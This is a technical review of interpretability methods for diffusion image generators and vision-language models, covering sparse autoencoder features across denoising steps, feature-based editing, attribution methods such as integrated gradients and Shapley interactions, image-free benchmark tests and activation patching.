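Before they had feature dictionaries, researchers edited images by changing the internal activations of diffusion models. Much of this work used the bottleneck, the block in the middle of a U-Net where the grid is smallest. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) give several examples in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. Two groups altered the bottleneck's hidden states directly, and another computed the Jacobian from the noisy image to the bottleneck and used its strongest directions for editing. Such directions can be useful, but they have no labels saying what they change, and most of the methods are designed for particular kinds of edit.

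In 2024, Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one step. The features were easy to interpret, but a single step can't show how features change during generation.

Surkov and colleagues decomposed a block's update, which is its output minus its input. If a block receives (3, 1) and outputs (3, 2), its update is (0, 1). Researchers commonly train dictionaries on either updates or whole hidden states. A dictionary trained on updates describes only what that block added. One trained on whole hidden states also covers what earlier blocks added, but a feature's activation then doesn't show which block added it.

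The best block to use depends on the purpose. Tinaz's team located objects most accurately from a block just after the bottleneck, and least accurately from the bottleneck itself because its grid is so coarse. Baker's *ESSI* (2026) got its best preliminary results for removing objects from SDXL Turbo's pictures by using the last block before the bottleneck.

To handle the steps, one can train a separate dictionary for each step, share one dictionary across all steps, give a shared dictionary the step number, or join the hidden states from many steps into one long vector and decompose that.

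### One prompt from noise to picture

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training data were updates from three blocks, collected over 200,000 prompts. Each dictionary had 5,120 features, with 10 or 20 active at a time, and training took an hour or less on one GPU. The dictionaries explained only 50–63% of the variance in the bottleneck block's updates from the run with the prompt.

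To name the features, the researchers generated 40,000 more pictures and had existing vision models outline and label the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. This method avoids asking a language model to summarize a few examples, but it can only name features after objects that the vision models recognize.

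The method uses the feature names to predict where an object will appear. For the prompt "a lighthouse in fog", it turns the names of the most active features at each of the bottleneck's 64 positions into a word embedding. It then marks the positions whose embedding is close enough to that of "lighthouse".

Suppose the finished lighthouse covers 8 positions, the prediction made at step 1 covers 11, and they have 4 in common. Together they cover 15 positions, so the overlap score (intersection over union) is 4/15, or 0.27. This is close to the measured average at step 1, which was about 0.26 for objects from 5,000 new prompts. The model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable at that point. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as good as they would get, although errors in the vision models' outlines also limited the scores.

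The starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, including its layout, because the sampler used here normally adds no new noise along the way. The result is still interesting because such a simple method can already read part of the layout after a few blocks of computation. Some of the score may also come from typical compositions, since a lighthouse in a photograph often stands near the middle.

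The researchers tested what can still change at each stage by editing the bottleneck during the first 40% of the process, the next 40% or the last 20%. In some edits, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its feature directions there and subtracting them everywhere else. In others, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or sandy beaches at every position.

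| Result | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object centred in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture more similar to the style or setting | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Perceptual change from the style edit (LPIPS, 0 = none) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

This suggests that boosting the lighthouse's features in the top right quarter during steps 1–20 would probably put the lighthouse there. During steps 21–40, the same edit would mostly fail, and it might turn something already in that corner into a second lighthouse. In one of the study's examples, an edit meant to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book. Boosting a painting feature during steps 21–40 would probably make the whole scene look more like a painting without moving the lighthouse. During steps 41–50, either edit would change little besides fine texture.

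The features also become more specific. In a picture of a church, the predicted area at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because separate features represented them by then. Across the dictionary, the average similarity between the names of different features fell from 0.433 at the first step to 0.344 at the last.

Moving objects in the early stage required an edit ten times as strong as in the middle stage. The researchers think this is because a U-Net has skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck, and because the edit doesn't affect the run with the empty prompt. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a decision is final, since the information may have taken another route.

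### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

Tinaz and colleagues expect other architectures to learn similar concepts, since they think the concepts come mainly from the denoising task. But dictionaries can be hard to train on diffusion transformers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) worked on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion weights. More than 99% of the features in their first dictionaries never became active, even though the reconstructions could explain over 60% of the variance. This was probably because a few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the hidden states.

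They rescaled the hidden states before training so that every direction varied by the same amount, which brought the share of dead features below 30%. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case among 150 dictionaries for two smaller diffusion transformers. One dictionary explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. Subtracting the average hidden state before training generally brought more features into use. Anyone who reports a reconstruction score for a generator should therefore also report how many features are active.

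Shabalin and colleagues also compared their features with the model's neurons. A vision-language model wrote a description for each feature or neuron, then judged which pictures fitted it. Neurons generally scored lower than features, although a few scored extremely well. This is some evidence that neurons are not easy to interpret, at least in an image generator. But the hidden states came from single-step generation, where the input is pure noise. Neurons might be easier to interpret in the later steps of a longer process.

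ITDA, a variant that uses actual hidden states as its dictionary instead of learning directions, got about the same automatic score as the sparse autoencoder, but inspection showed that their features differed. ITDA's mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's represented more objects, such as hats and faces.

Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. Adding a feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers added features during the first five of seven steps, because doing so at every step produced visible artifacts. They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what earlier layers have produced.

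### Following a feature from step to step

Separate dictionaries for different steps need matching, just as separate dictionaries for images and text do. Tinaz and colleagues matched their style features by comparing names, which works only if the names are right.

*TIDE* avoids the matching problem by using one dictionary for all steps and adjusting its input to the current step:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

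The scale and shift depend on the step and start from values that the diffusion transformer uses for a similar purpose. Suppose a number in the hidden state is typically 4 at an early step and 1 at a later step for the same concept. A scale of −0.75 at the early step would reduce the 4 by 75%, to 1, and one feature could then cover both steps.

The researchers trained such a dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, a diffusion transformer. On new data, the step adjustment made a fairly small difference to reconstruction. It reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture, without any step adjustment, raised the cosine similarity more, to 0.962.

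The active features changed most abruptly around the step when outlines appeared in the picture, which fits the coarse-to-fine order found in Stable Diffusion. The dictionary also had features for "near", "far" and "shadow". The paper acknowledges that its feature-based edits still have trouble with complex scenes and don't match the best specialized editing methods.

A shared dictionary can show that a feature is active at steps 20, 30 and 40, but not whether something new happened at each of them. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tackle this by separating what is new from what the model carries forward. They recorded the bottleneck's updates at six of the 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each recorded step i, they fitted a linear prediction from the previous one and kept the remainder:

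r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the update at one position, after rescaling, and W_i and b_i are the fitted values. Suppose one number takes the values 0, 0, 2, 1.8 and 1.62 over five recorded steps, and each value is normally 0.9 times the one before. The remainders are then 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0, so a dictionary for the remainders has to describe only the change at the third step instead of three nonzero values.

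The method, ReSAE, joins the first update and the five remainders into one vector and trains a single dictionary on such vectors. Each feature then has its own pattern of activity over time. For 64% of the features, at least 60% of the activity fell on one transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% of features in a dictionary trained on the raw values. One feature, for example, responded to necklaces on display busts and was strongest at the last step.

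To test whether the features record timing correctly, Yeung's team changed the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and made the switch at one of four steps. They used a linear classifier to predict the step from the difference in feature activations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Variance explained |
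| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate for each step, trained on remainders | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Shared across steps | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| Joined steps, raw values | 31% | 33% | 58% |

The dictionaries that reconstruct the original values best are the worst at timing, so the choice depends on what one wants to know. When all features are used, separate dictionaries have an advantage because each feature belongs to one step, so its activation shows the timing. With only five features, ReSAE does about as well and can also follow a feature over time. Even without a classifier, the timing of the five ReSAE features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of cases.

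ReSAE also did better than a dictionary modelled on TIDE's in a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes. With five features, it correctly identified the step at which the class label changed 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other dictionary and 33% for guessing. Much of the information about the step came from the size of the resulting change, since an earlier switch alters more. With size removed, the two dictionaries did equally well on this test.

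Yeung and colleagues studied one layer in each model, and they say that what a feature means and what it causes are still open questions. For example, we may know that a feature entered the process at step 20 but not whether it represents a tiger.

### When an edit works but the name is wrong

Suppose we suppress a "lighthouse" feature and the lighthouse disappears. The feature clearly influences the picture, but it might stand for tall buildings in general, or for coasts. Suppressing it in other pictures can help us decide, since this would probably remove chimneys if the feature stands for tall buildings and beaches if it stands for coasts.

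Adding the early "cartoon" feature in Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 77% of pictures more similar to the words associated with cartoons, as measured by CLIP, but the feature's name is still doubtful. The test counted any increase, however small, and a meaningless change might well produce one about half the time. In the published examples, the pictures had new layouts but didn't look like cartoons. Either the feature had the wrong name or the model couldn't yet turn it into a style, and we can't tell which from the edit alone.

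Baker measures such side effects more systematically in SDXL Turbo, using the same features to remove an object from pictures that contain it and to insert it into others. Baker's method, ESSI, chooses these features by outlining the object in generated pictures and ranking features by how much more active they are on it than on other objects. It then keeps the smallest set that lets a linear classifier tell the object from its background almost as well as it can with all features.

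The removal test covered 20 objects in 50 styles. The insertion score is the change in a classifier's score for the new object divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. These are the results with edit strengths chosen by generating and scoring pictures:

| Method | Object removed | Other objects still recognized | Styles still recognized | Insertion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
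| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 2.64 |
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 2.48 |
| CASL | 19.1% | 81.2% | 79.9% | 0.51 |

SAeUron, an earlier method, searches for the best features by generating pictures, which takes about 9,000 times as much compute as ESSI's selection. It removes more objects than ESSI but causes slightly more damage. On insertion, CASL's edits changed the scores of other objects about twice as much as the score of the intended one. Baker notes that CASL was designed for a different model and tested on faces, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

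High scores for the other objects make a wrong name less likely, but only for the alternatives on the list. If the list contains horses but no cows or zebras, a feature for hoofed animals could pass as a horse feature. The insertion score also ignores the direction of change, so making a picture less like a horse can count as much as making it more like one.

A correctly named feature can still have side effects, since what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, as with the two features for "green". Xu and colleagues examined this in 1,000 cases such as turning a dress red. For each feature, they averaged the image embeddings of the 64 picture patches that activated it most strongly. They picked the feature whose average best matched the request. Searching for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses, so a second version subtracted the embedding of "dress" from that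 of "red dress" before searching.

The second version improved the intended edit with every dictionary, but it didn't consistently reduce changes elsewhere in the picture. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference edit, which used the full difference between the hidden states for the original and desired pictures. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best-scoring strength in each case. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without bringing the dress any closer to the request.

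### Video and sound

There is much less work on video generators. Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *EraseSAE* (September 2026) that nobody had previously studied sparse autoencoders in text-to-video diffusion models. They built one to remove chosen content, such as nudity or the faces of particular celebrities. One part of its dictionary describes the background, and the other reserves a group of features for each unwanted concept. Training uses masks that show where the concept appears, so these features are closer to probes than to features discovered without labels.

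Subtracting the nudity features from HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, reduced the rate at which a detector found nudity from 68.1% to only 51.3%. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 7.1% by using the features mainly to locate the content at each step, then steering those regions towards a harmless prompt. The features evidently locate the content well, but most of the reduction comes from steering towards the harmless prompt. The result is therefore little evidence that the feature directions themselves control what the model generates.

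In video, a feature also has to follow an object from frame to frame. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on models that analyse video rather than generate it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders found features with clear meanings, but the features didn't stay active consistently enough to track a concept across frames. In a generator, features would also need to stay consistent across denoising steps.

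For music, *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) trained dictionaries on MusicGen, which produces audio tokens one after another, without denoising. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) tried steering music diffusion models with sparse autoencoder features, among other methods. It found that a few neighbouring attention layers control most of the musical concepts tested, from tempo to instruments, and that steering worked better when limited to those layers. It still describes the interpretability of audio diffusion models as largely unexplored.

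*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest equivalent to the stages of image formation. It follows DiffRhythm, a music generator, through 32 steps on 500 prompts. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, then timbre, then loudness. The paper's dictionary decomposes the compressed audio code, so it shows when a property appears in the unfinished music but not how the generator's layers produce it. The linear readouts were much more accurate for pitch (75–87%) than for loudness in DiffRhythm's code (below 50%), so some of the apparent delay in loudness may come from a poor readout.

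## Attributing an output to parts of the input

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to one output, without naming anything inside the model. People usually view the scores as a heat map.

Every method explains a number f(x) computed from the input x, such as the probability that LLaVA gives to the token "dog".

### Gradients, attention and removal

The simplest score is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast f changes when pixel value i changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every pixel. The gradient can mislead when the model is already certain. Suppose f has a single input and f(x) = min(x, 1), so f stops rising once x reaches 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although this input is the only reason f isn't zero.

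Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline b, such as a black picture, and moving towards x in small steps:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

In the example with b = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for this input and for the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is a black picture, the pixels of a perfectly black dog all score zero.

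Grad-CAM estimates which image regions contain patterns that raise the score f. It uses a late layer, where each channel k is a small grid of activations Aᵏ. It averages the gradient of f with respect to Aᵏ over the grid to get a weight wₖ, then computes ReLU(Σ wₖAᵏ). The resulting map is as coarse as the layer's grid. Some gradient-based heat maps barely change when the model's weights are randomised, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that it reflects what the model has learned.

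Attention maps require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights. In LLaVA, the weights from the last text position to the 576 image positions show where one attention head collected its information. Agarwal objects that these weights show where signals go but not whether they affect the output. Masking a region with high attention may leave the answer unchanged. The hidden state at an image position may also contain information from other patches by the time the head reads it.

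Removal tests whether the model would have given the same answer without some part of the input. The researcher replaces a patch with a blank or average one, or a word with a mask token, and measures how far f falls. However, the model may behave oddly on an input with parts replaced. If two patches carry the same information, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

### Whether the scores find the right patches

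Neo and colleagues checked integrated gradients on LLaVA-1.5 by removing some of the visual tokens, putting an average token in their place, and counting how many correct identifications of an object became wrong.

| Visual tokens removed | Describing the picture | Asked if the object is there | Answering a question about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33 on average) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
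| 40 with the highest gradient scores | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 76.9% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| 40 at random | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Causing the same drop in the model's performance took about three times as many tokens when they were chosen by gradient scores. Neo and colleagues concluded that information about an object stays near the object's position in the picture. Agarwal cites the same result as evidence that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models. However, the choice of pictures favoured the object tokens, because Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which covering the object with noise made the model miss it.

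Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InternVL3.5, with a similar filter. When asked to list the objects in a picture, the smaller LLaVA named the target 58.1% of the time. This fell to 19.4% without the object's tokens (8% of the total), but only to 44.0% without an equal number of tokens chosen using gradients.

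Removing fewer tokens gave the opposite result. Removing only the interior of the object, 3% of all tokens, left accuracy at 55.3%, while removing the 1% of tokens with the highest gradient scores lowered it to 52.7%. The order was the same in the other two models, though the difference in InternVL3.5 was tiny. So the gradients did identify influential tokens. They probably didn't capture that an object's tokens are redundant and that the model fails only when nearly all of them are removed, which a list with one score per token cannot show.

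### Dividing the credit between a picture and a text

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with overlapping parts by averaging over the orders in which one could add them. Consider a model that reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and gives its confidence that the patient has pneumonia:

| Input | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| X-ray only | 0.30 |
| Notes only | 0.70 |
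| Both | 0.80 |

The X-ray adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes after the notes, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The notes add 0.60 if they come first and 0.50 if they come after the X-ray, so their Shapley value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither.

The interaction measures how far the two inputs depart from simply adding up:

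0.80 − 0.30 − 0.70 + 0.10 = −0.10

A negative interaction means that the inputs together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. They may contain the same evidence, or they may conflict.

Separate heat maps would have hidden most of this. A map of the X-ray, made with the notes present, spreads only 0.10 across the image, while a map of the notes spreads 0.50 across the text. Software usually rescales each map to the full range of colours, so the two would look equally strong. Neither would show that the X-ray alone adds 0.20, or that half of that 0.20 becomes redundant once the model has the notes.

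The two Shapley values don't show the interaction either. If the confidence had been 0.20 with the X-ray alone and 0.60 with the notes alone, the Shapley values would still be 0.15 and 0.55, but the interaction would be +0.10.

*MM-SHAP* (2022) turns Shapley values into a contribution score for each modality. It computes a Shapley value φ for every patch and word, adds up the absolute values separately for text (Φ_T) and image (Φ_I), and reports the text's share as Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I). *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extends this to models that write several tokens, where each input part has one Shapley value per output token. It rescales the values so that every output token counts equally, then averages them over the answer.

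In all four models tested, each with seven billion weights, the text contributed more than the image on every task. The image contributed more to the models' explanations than to their answers. A large share for the text is hard to interpret, though, because the text includes the question, which the model needs to produce a relevant answer. Averaging over words can also hide a strong dependence on the image. If the image's share is 0.8 for the word "dog" and 0.1 for each of four other words, the average is 0.24.

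### Answering without the picture

A blunter test removes the image entirely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it scored higher than all the frontier models tested and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used benchmark, without the images.

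The 70–80% figure gives the models credit for lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, c:

(accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

With four options, a model that scores 40% without pictures and 50% with them keeps 80% of its accuracy when the pictures are removed. Subtracting the 25% expected by guessing from both scores lowers this ratio to 15/25, or 60%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had similar raw ratios on two benchmarks, 0.83 and 0.85, but the correction lowered them to 0.27 and 0.66.

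How much accuracy a model loses without the image also depends on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models lost 34–61 percentage points without the image on questions written to depend on it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked for free-form answers to 522 questions that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, so it clearly relied on what it was shown, though people scored much higher, at 93.1%.

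A blind test shows whether a model can answer without the picture, but not whether it ignores the picture when it has one. In the pneumonia example, the notes alone give a confidence of 0.70, but adding the X-ray still raises it to 0.80. Changing the picture while keeping the question tests more directly whether the model uses the picture. Ye and colleagues made pairs of coordinate plots in which one named point moves, so that the correct answer changes. A model passes a pair only if it gets both plots right, so it fails if it gives the same answer to both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B passed 45.5% of the pairs before any further training.

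### Agarwal's case against separate explanations

In June 2025, Agarwal argued that people should stop relying on single-modality explanations for multimodal models. The pneumonia model that ignores the X-ray, while separate maps suggest that it uses both inputs, illustrates the problem. Agarwal proposes three criteria for a better explanation:

1. **Modality influence.** Replace one modality with a neutral input and measure the change in the output (Δf) and in the explanation (ΔE). There should be constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that ΔE ≥ αΔf − β for every input.
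2. **Synergistic faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should leave the output almost the same, and removing only those parts should change it a lot.
3. **Unified stability.** Changes that preserve the meaning of an input should barely affect its explanation, and a tiny change in one modality should barely affect the explanation for another. In one of Agarwal's examples, a slight change to a photograph of a dog left the caption the same but made the concept "memes" score higher than "puppy".

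The formulas need correcting. Agarwal wants ΔE to be near zero when the model ignores a modality, but the inequality only sets a lower limit on ΔE. In the X-ray case Δf is zero, so the misleading heat map passes however much it changes. The second criterion rejects it, because removing the highlighted parts of the lungs has no effect on the output. However, Agarwal applies this criterion to every modality, so it would also reject a correct explanation that the model ignored the X-ray, since removing any part of the X-ray leaves the output unchanged.

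The X-ray example doesn't require a new kind of explanation either. If the model ignores the X-ray, its confidence is the same with and without the image, so the X-ray's Shapley value and the interaction between the inputs are both zero. Running the model once without the X-ray would show that something is wrong. Agarwal's argument is stronger for models that use both inputs, where the meaning of an image region can depend on a word.

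Two methods published in August 2025 handle such cases. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the four-term interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word, averaged over random selections of the other parts. Wang and Wang applied it to ViLT, which picks its answer from a fixed list. Asked about the colour of a white bottle top in an image of a fridge, ViLT answered "orange", and the method found strong positive interactions between words in the question and patches showing colourful objects lower in the fridge. One explanation took 70 seconds on a laptop.

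Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, present FIxLIP, which explains how well CLIP thinks a picture and a text match. It masks many combinations M of patches and words and fits the formula

f(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sums run over the parts and pairs of parts that remain visible. In one example, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch with the word "dollar" on it.

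The team also combined four pictures into one, named some of the objects in the text, and scored how well each method linked the words to the right pictures. Random scores would get 0.25. An established gradient method fell from 0.68 with one named object to 0.28 with four, while FIxLIP with Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86 in the same two cases. The gap is partly built into the test, because a method that gives each part of the input a single score can't show which word belongs to which region. But this is the limitation Agarwal complained about, and interaction methods such as FIxLIP address it for pairs of parts.

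Methods that attribute an output to pairs of input parts don't yet work for chatbots. CLIP encodes pictures and texts separately, so 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked texts give a million measurements from 2,000 encodings. A model like LLaVA would have to process the text positions again for every combination. Pairs may also not be enough if dozens of tokens over an object carry redundant information.

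### From a prompt word to a region of the picture

People often want to know which part of a generated image corresponds to which word of the prompt. DAAM, a 2022 method, maps this for U-Nets by adding up the cross-attention weights between a word and each image position over heads, layers and denoising steps. For the prompt "a lighthouse in fog", the map for "lighthouse" should cover the tower.

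Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, developed a method for diffusion transformers such as FLUX:

1. Choose some one-word concepts, such as "lighthouse" and "sky", and encode them with the model's text encoder.
2. In each layer, process the concepts with the weights meant for prompt tokens. The concepts can attend to the image and to one another.
3. Prevent the image and the prompt from attending to the concepts, so that the picture stays the same.
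4. At each image position, take the dot product of the attention output there with the attention output of every concept, and use softmax to turn the results into shares.
5. Average the maps over several layers.

The researchers tested the maps on real photographs, which they encoded and mixed with noise. On photographs with one main object, the maps' average overlap with the true outline was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention weights and 64.6% for DAAM on another generator, SDXL. On photographs with several kinds of object, the scores were 51.4%, 27.0% and 11.0%, respectively.

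These scores show that the maps locate objects well, but not that a word caused the object to appear. ConceptAttention can produce a map for "sky" even if the prompt never contains that word, so such a map can't be an attribution to the prompt. One could test a word's influence by removing it and generating the picture again from the same noise, but this may change the whole layout and leave no matching region to compare.

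### Long answers

Attribution methods explain a single score, but a captioning model gives a separate probability for each token. Adding these probabilities produces one score, but gives "a" and "the" the same weight as "cat". Explaining each token separately avoids this problem but produces dozens of attribution maps.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, let the user select the tokens. Their method, EAGLE, divides the picture into regions and builds up a set S, each time adding the region that most increases

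F(S) = Σ p(token | only S) + Σ (1 − p(token | everything except S))

The first sum is high if the regions are enough to produce the chosen tokens, and the second is high if they are necessary. With 50 regions, the search tries 1,275 sets. EAGLE took more than four minutes to explain a caption from LLaVA-1.5, compared with 15 seconds for a gradient-based method, but used less than half the memory. It also did better in tests that add or remove regions in order of importance, as expected, since its search optimises almost the same thing.

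EAGLE also tracks how a token's probability changes as regions of the image appear. If the probability hardly changes, the token probably comes from word patterns the model has learned rather than from the image. But EAGLE computes each probability given the earlier words of the answer, so it can miss a region's indirect influence. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that a cat is perched on a banana tree. After "banana", the model may be able to predict "tree" with little help from the image. EAGLE would then attribute little of "tree" to the region that led to "banana", even though that region influenced both words.

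### The same map from different computations

Even a perfect map of the important patches doesn't show what the model computes from them. For example, Schaumlöffel and colleagues had models draw a box around an object. Removing the object's tokens lowered the success rate from 35.3% to 5.9% in the smaller LLaVA and from 72.6% to 11.3% in InternVL3.5. A map based on removal would highlight the object in both cases.

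The team then shuffled the tokens within the object's outline. LLaVA's success rate stayed at 35.3%, while InternVL3.5's fell to 37.7%. LLaVA apparently relies only on which positions contain some part of the object, but InternVL3.5 seems to use the arrangement of the parts as well.

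## Changing internal states to find the computation

Shuffling an object's tokens revealed a difference between LLaVA and InternVL3.5 that a map could not, but it changed only the language model's input. Researchers can also change hidden states partway through a run. If copying one hidden state from a run on a puppy image into a run on a goat image makes the model answer "puppy", that state carries the difference between the two animals in a form that later layers use.

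### Activation patching

This technique is called activation patching or causal tracing. It takes three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model gets a photograph of a puppy on grass and the question "Is this a puppy or a goat?" The researcher records the hidden states.
2. In the changed run, the model gets a photograph of a goat on grass and the same question.
3. The patched run repeats the changed run, except that the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

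The last step is to measure how much of the answer "puppy" has returned. Let d be the model's score (logit) for "puppy" minus its score for "goat". Then

share restored = (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_clean − d_changed)

Here is an example with invented scores, treating the two words as the only possible answers:

| Run | Score for "puppy" | Score for "goat" | d | Probability of "puppy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
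| Clean | 6 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Changed | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5% |
| Patched | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% |

The patch restores 4/7, or 57%, of the difference in scores and 73% of the difference in probability. A weaker patch that raised d from −3 to −2 would restore 14% of the difference in scores but only 8% of the difference in probability. Papers differ in which measure they use, so their percentages aren't always comparable.

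Overwriting all 576 visual tokens at the start would fully restore the clean answer without showing where the computation happens. Researchers therefore overwrite the state at one layer and position at a time and look for large effects. For LLaVA, which has 32 layers and about 600 positions, this takes about 19,000 runs per pair of photographs.

The direction of copying matters too. Suppose two attention heads each carry enough information to produce "puppy". Copying either head's state from the puppy run into the goat run restores "puppy", but copying either head's goat state into the puppy run changes little, because the other head still supplies the information. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

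### A fair alternative to a picture

With text, the changed run is easy to set up by replacing one word with another of the same token length. Early patching work on vision-language models instead added random noise to the image embeddings, which degrades the original image information without substituting a different image. The noise can push hidden states outside the range the later layers encountered in training, and a patch may then seem important only because it repairs that damage.

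Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, built matched image pairs that differ in one property. Some pairs, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, came from existing collections that label each image's subject, action and setting. Other pairs differed in a facial expression or an object's state. The team also used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, so that a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair.

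Patching with matched pairs pointed to feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and an older model, BLIP. Patching with noise pointed only to the last layer. Nobody knows which layers truly matter, and Golovanevsky and colleagues favour the matched pairs partly because earlier work on text models also found the middle layers important. In BLIP, the repainted pictures gave nearly the same results as the collected ones, which supports their choice.

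The two images in a pair can differ in unintended ways. Photographs from a collection also differ in lighting and background, and Stable Diffusion sometimes adds an extra finger. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a more controlled pair, in which only the colour of an object's pixels changes, such as a yellow banana turned purple. These pairs helped locate a mechanism that controls whether a model answers with the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour.

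Patching also roughly shows how the answer forms in LLaVA. The largest effects were at the correct option in the question ("puppy") in the earlier layers, and at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer, in later layers. *V-SEAM* (2025) patched LLaVA and another model, InstructBLIP, on questions about materials, vehicles, animals and spatial relations, and found similar patterns in both. For each type of question, it also lists the ten attention heads that helped the answer most and the ten that hurt it most.

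### Styles and objects in image generators

In an image generator, the changed run uses a damaged or different prompt. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Basu, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the embedding of a phrase such as "Van Gogh", which made Stable Diffusion ignore the style. They then restored one layer at a time from the clean run, at every denoising step, and used CLIP to score how well the image matched the original prompt.

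In the U-Net, many layers could restore an attribute, but the layers differed from one attribute to another. For example, the first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. For all four attributes, the only place that mattered in the text encoder was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Changing that layer's weights could remove a style in under a second.

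Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such place in two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders. They then gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers in the U-Net a prompt without the artist's name, while the rest received the full prompt. In SD-XL, changing the input to three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to control a style, an object or a fact. In DeepFloyd, the right layers depended on the prompt. For example, they were different for facts about the British monarch and the US president.

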